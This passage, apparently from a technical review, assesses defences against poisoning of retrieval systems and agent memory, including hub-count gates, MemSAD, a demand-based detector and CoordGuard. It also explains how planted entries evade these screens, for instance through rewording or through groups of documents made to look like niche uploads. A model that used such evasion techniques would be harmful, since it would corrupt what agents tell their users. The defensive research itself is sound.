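The gate flagged 94% of natural hubs in a second collection, which contained general web text. The paper concludes that the count alone can't separate natural hubs from planted ones, so the decision has to rest on something else, such as the document's source.

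The high rate for natural hubs follows almost directly from the test design. Natural hubs were defined as the 1% of documents with the highest k-occurrence, and the gate was set to flag about 1% of documents by nearly the same count. The gate's limit was only 0.07% of sample queries, about four of the 5,571.

A higher limit might work better. The median natural hub appeared for 0.11% of the sample queries, and 99% of natural hubs appeared for less than about 0.3%. The concept-specific hubs in the main test averaged 6.6%. A limit of 0.3% would have admitted nearly all natural hubs and probably caught most of the strong planted ones, but it would have let through more of the weaker planted ones.

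### Does anisotropy help the defender?

Pathak and Sharma argue that when embeddings lie in a narrow cone, an entry close to one subject is close to them all. If so, a concept-specific hub would show up in the overall count, and the developer wouldn't need a separate count for each subject.

To find vectors that rank highly on only one subject, they applied an increasing penalty for popularity on other subjects. The table shows the results in percent.

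| Penalty | Queries in general that retrieve the hub | Queries on the target subject that retrieve it | Hubs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21.1 | 93 | 100 |
| 2 | 6.6 | 59 | 100 |
| 4 | 1.1 | 25 | 92.5 |
| 8 | 0.0 | 7 | 35.5 |

The two retrieval rates fall together, as the argument predicts. But the gate could have caught these hubs even if anisotropy had not made them easier to detect. Each subject had about 31 queries on average, and roughly half were in the gate's sample. A hub retrieved for 59% of its subject's queries would appear for about nine of the sampled ones, more than twice the number needed to flag it, even if no query about another subject retrieved it.

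The encoder comparison doesn't support the argument either, because the gate caught only 58% of concept-specific hubs on E5-large, the most anisotropic encoder, and all of them on the other four.

Pathak and Sharma report one exception, TREC-COVID, a set of only 50 queries about the pandemic, where an effective hub could evade both the overall count and a count by subject. They attribute this to the subject's isolation, but a shortage of sample queries could have the same effect. Money transfers might have both problems in a personal memory, since they have little to do with the user's other subjects and the user may rarely ask about them.

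New subjects cause a similar problem. In Pathak (2026), in *Coverage Is Not Redundancy*, a single sample query on a new subject can reveal that the user's interests have changed, but the gate needs several before it can flag a hub there. Suppose it needs $d$ more queries that retrieve the hub. If the hub has already appeared $H$ times before the system starts adding new queries to the sample, the total number of appearances is

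$$E=\min(K,\,H+d),$$

where $K$ is how often the hub would appear if nobody removed it. The formula assumes that each later appearance adds one new query to the sample. With $H=2$ and $d=4$, the agent reads the hub six times before the gate removes it. If the user asks only three such questions, the gate never does.

### Groups that look like ordinary uploads

The gate was designed to catch single entries that many queries retrieve. It does little against the attack in *Coverage Is Not Containment*, where Pathak and Sharma plant ten documents for one query. When they ran the attack with ordinary text, a language model repeated the planted claim for 88% of the targeted queries.

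A screen could also look at new documents as a group. The difficulty is that someone who uploads several documents on a niche subject produces a similar group, in an area that few sample queries cover. Let $A$ be the distribution of planted groups and $B$ that of legitimate ones. For any screen that sees only the new embeddings and the sample queries,

$$\Pr_A[\text{flag}]-\Pr_B[\text{flag}]\le \mathrm{TV}(A,B).$$

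The total-variation distance $\mathrm{TV}(A,B)$ is the largest difference between an event's probabilities under the two distributions. The bound follows because the screen flagging a group is one such event. If the distance is 0.05 and the screen flags 1% of legitimate groups, it can catch at most 6% of planted ones.

The bound matters only if the distance is small, and the proof doesn't establish that it is. This was tested by training a classifier on thousands of planted and legitimate groups. The classifier separated planted groups perfectly from ordinary uploads, but did no better than chance at separating them from legitimate uploads in the same poorly covered areas. At a false-positive rate of 1% on a mixture of legitimate uploads, it caught 4.2% of the attacks.

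This is good evidence that the problem is hard, but one classifier's failure doesn't rule out a better one. The result also depends on how common such niche uploads are. If they made up less than 1% of legitimate uploads, a developer could flag all of them, catch nearly all the attacks and still stay within the 1% limit.

Pathak and Sharma then tested a detector that works at retrieval and can measure how many different queries retrieve a group of entries. It flags a search when recent entries dominate the results and hardly any other queries retrieve them. In a test with 300 attacks and 300 legitimate uploads, it caught every attack at a 1% false-positive rate.

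They caution that demand is a weaker signal when the targeted query is popular, when the planted entries are no longer new, or when the attacker can influence the record of queries. The attacks in this test weren't adapted to the detector. The detector may also work poorly on a personal memory. If a user tells an agent about a new trip and then asks one question about it, the relevant notes are all recent and only one query has retrieved them, as in an attack.

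The bound doesn't apply to screens based on an entry's text or author. It also has little bearing on universal hubs, which stand out individually.

### MemSAD: a screen for agent memory

MemSAD, the defence that Gowda developed, is designed for agents. It compares each new entry with the user's past queries and scores it by

$$s(d)=\tfrac12\max_j\cos(q_j,d)+\tfrac12\,\frac1M\sum_{j=1}^{M}\cos(q_j,d).$$

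The first half responds to an entry aimed at one query, and the second half responds to an entry that resembles many queries. MemSAD rejects an entry if its score is more than two standard deviations above the average for a reference set of harmless entries. The main test used a reference set of 50 entries.

Gowda's "gradient-coupling" theorem covers only the first half. If $q^*$ is the past query most similar to the entry, the detection score is the entry's cosine with $q^*$, which is also its retrieval score for that query. Any small change in the vector that lowers one must therefore lower the other equally. This is nearly true by definition, but it means an attacker targeting that query can't gradually lower the entry's detection score without also making the entry less similar to the query.

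The theorem assumes vectors of length 1 and continuous changes to them, and it protects a targeted query only if that query is in the history. For the full score, it also assumes that lowering the average similarity doesn't strongly raise the maximum. The theorem concerns similarity rather than rank, so an entry below the limit can still reach the top k when the memory holds few relevant notes.

Real attackers change words, which moves the vector in discrete steps. Gowda found that rewording let 80% to 100% of planted entries pass screening without lowering their retrieval rate. Their similarity fell by only 0.01 to 0.02, so many of them were presumably close to the limit before rewording.

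In the main test, which used MiniLM and 1,000 synthetic memories, MemSAD caught 40% of MINJA's entries and 20% of InjecMEM's, with no false positives. It caught none of AgentPoison's entries when calibrated on ordinary queries and all of them when the calibration queries contained the trigger phrase, which a developer wouldn't normally know. Gowda didn't test a universal hub.

MemSAD combined with other checks caught everything. One of those checks, a hidden statistical mark on every legitimate entry, had already caught everything on its own, so the combined result adds little evidence that MemSAD works.

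False positives depend heavily on the calibration queries. With queries from the right domain, MemSAD flagged 9% to 14% of harmless entries in a separate test. The rate rose to 37% when only half the queries came from that domain and to more than 95% with random queries. Useful notes resemble the user's questions, so a limit based on unrelated queries is low enough to flag them.

### Checking the retrieved entries together

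In *Consistency Is the Attack Surface*, a paper for The Web Conference 2027, Li, Guo and Xu present CoordGuard, which looks for planted passages that support one another. It gives each pair of retrieved passages the score

$$W_{ij}=\cos(p_i,p_j)\,\min\{\cos(q,p_i),\cos(q,p_j)\},$$

which is high only if the passages resemble each other and both resemble the query. It links pairs whose scores are unusually high for that search and picks out the most closely connected group. The always-on version removes that group whenever there is one.

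The main test used 1,000 queries from Natural Questions, with three passages planted and five retrieved per query. The table shows the share of queries on which the attack succeeded once a planted passage had been retrieved, and the share answered correctly without an attack.

| Version | Attack success (%) | Accuracy without an attack (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 57.6 | 32.8 |
| Always on, comparing passages with E5 | 16.7 | 19.2 |
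| Calibrated, comparing passages with Contriever | 33.1 | 31.5 |

The always-on version removed passages for about 90% of harmless queries. In 80% of the cases where this made an answer worse, the removed group contained the only evidence for the right answer. On HotpotQA's two-passage questions, it lowered accuracy by only 1.6 percentage points. The calibrated version removes a group only when its score exceeds that of 80% of harmless queries, so it should affect about 20% of them.

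An agent's memory may be closer to the bad case. If a user asks about a trip to Lisbon, the notes about that trip resemble both the question and one another, so the always-on version would tend to remove the notes the agent needs.

CoordGuard is also less suited to a single hub, because one planted passage can't form a group. In a controlled test with one planted passage, it reduced attack success from 48% to 21%. With two or three, the rate fell to 7–8%.

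### What does a flagged natural hub cost?

The false-positive rates in the next table aren't directly comparable, because some screens flag entries and others flag searches. Wrongly flagging a search affects one answer, while wrongly refusing an entry affects every later search that should have returned it.

| Screen | What it flags | False positives |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial Hubness Detector | Entries | 10 of about 5,000, at the setting that found all ten planted images |
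| Write-time gate | Entries | About 1% of random documents, 86% to 94% of natural hubs |
| MemSAD | Entries | 0% to 14%, or over 95% with unsuitable calibration queries |
| Demand-based detector | Searches | 1% |
| CoordGuard, always on | Searches | About 90% |
| CoordGuard, calibrated | Searches | About 20% |

The gate's 1% understates the loss. In that test, the median natural hub appeared for 0.11% of queries, about 11 times as often as an average document, which appeared for 0.01%. Natural hubs made up 1% of documents, so they filled roughly 11% of all places in the results, and refusing 86% of them would change about a tenth of what users see.

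Pathak measured the gate's effect on search quality, using samples of 3,000 TREC-COVID documents and 50 repeated queries. The gate acted on any document that at least six different sample queries retrieved. Quality fell even when nothing was planted. With one planted hub in the collection, NDCG@10 fell by 27% when the gate could only refuse new documents and by 45% when it could also remove old ones.

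The gate could keep nearly 97% of the documents in the collection and still block 64% of the times a search would have returned a relevant one. The net loss was smaller because other relevant documents sometimes replaced the blocked ones. A limit of six queries is strict for a collection about a single subject, where the same documents answer many questions. But a personal memory may also cover only a few subjects, with the same notes useful repeatedly.

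A retrieval count doesn't show whether an entry is popular because it is useful. *NeighborRetr* (2025), a training method for searching across images and text, treats some hubs as good and is designed to reduce only the bad ones. *Prediction hubs are context-informed frequent tokens in LLMs* points out that researchers have paid little attention to whether hubs are always a nuisance. In an agent's memory, "User is allergic to peanuts" could become a natural hub because the user often asks about food. If screening excluded that note, the agent might recommend a dish that contains peanuts.

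Using the count to decide which entries to check is therefore safer than using it to delete entries automatically. Chang and colleagues recommend scanning flagged documents for malicious content. When Gowda asked GPT-4o-mini to judge the text of new memories, it identified all 20 planted entries for each of the three attacks and flagged none of 50 harmless ones. However, the planted entries contained obvious commands, and a plausible false fact would be harder to spot.

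Each check took about 1.2 seconds. At that speed, checking all 1,000 notes in a personal memory would take 20 minutes, spread over the months in which the notes arrive. An agent could therefore check every note without counting reverse neighbours first. The count is more useful for a large shared memory, or for choosing which notes to show the user. The agent could keep using a frequently retrieved note from the user's own messages, but hold back one extracted from an email until the user confirms it.
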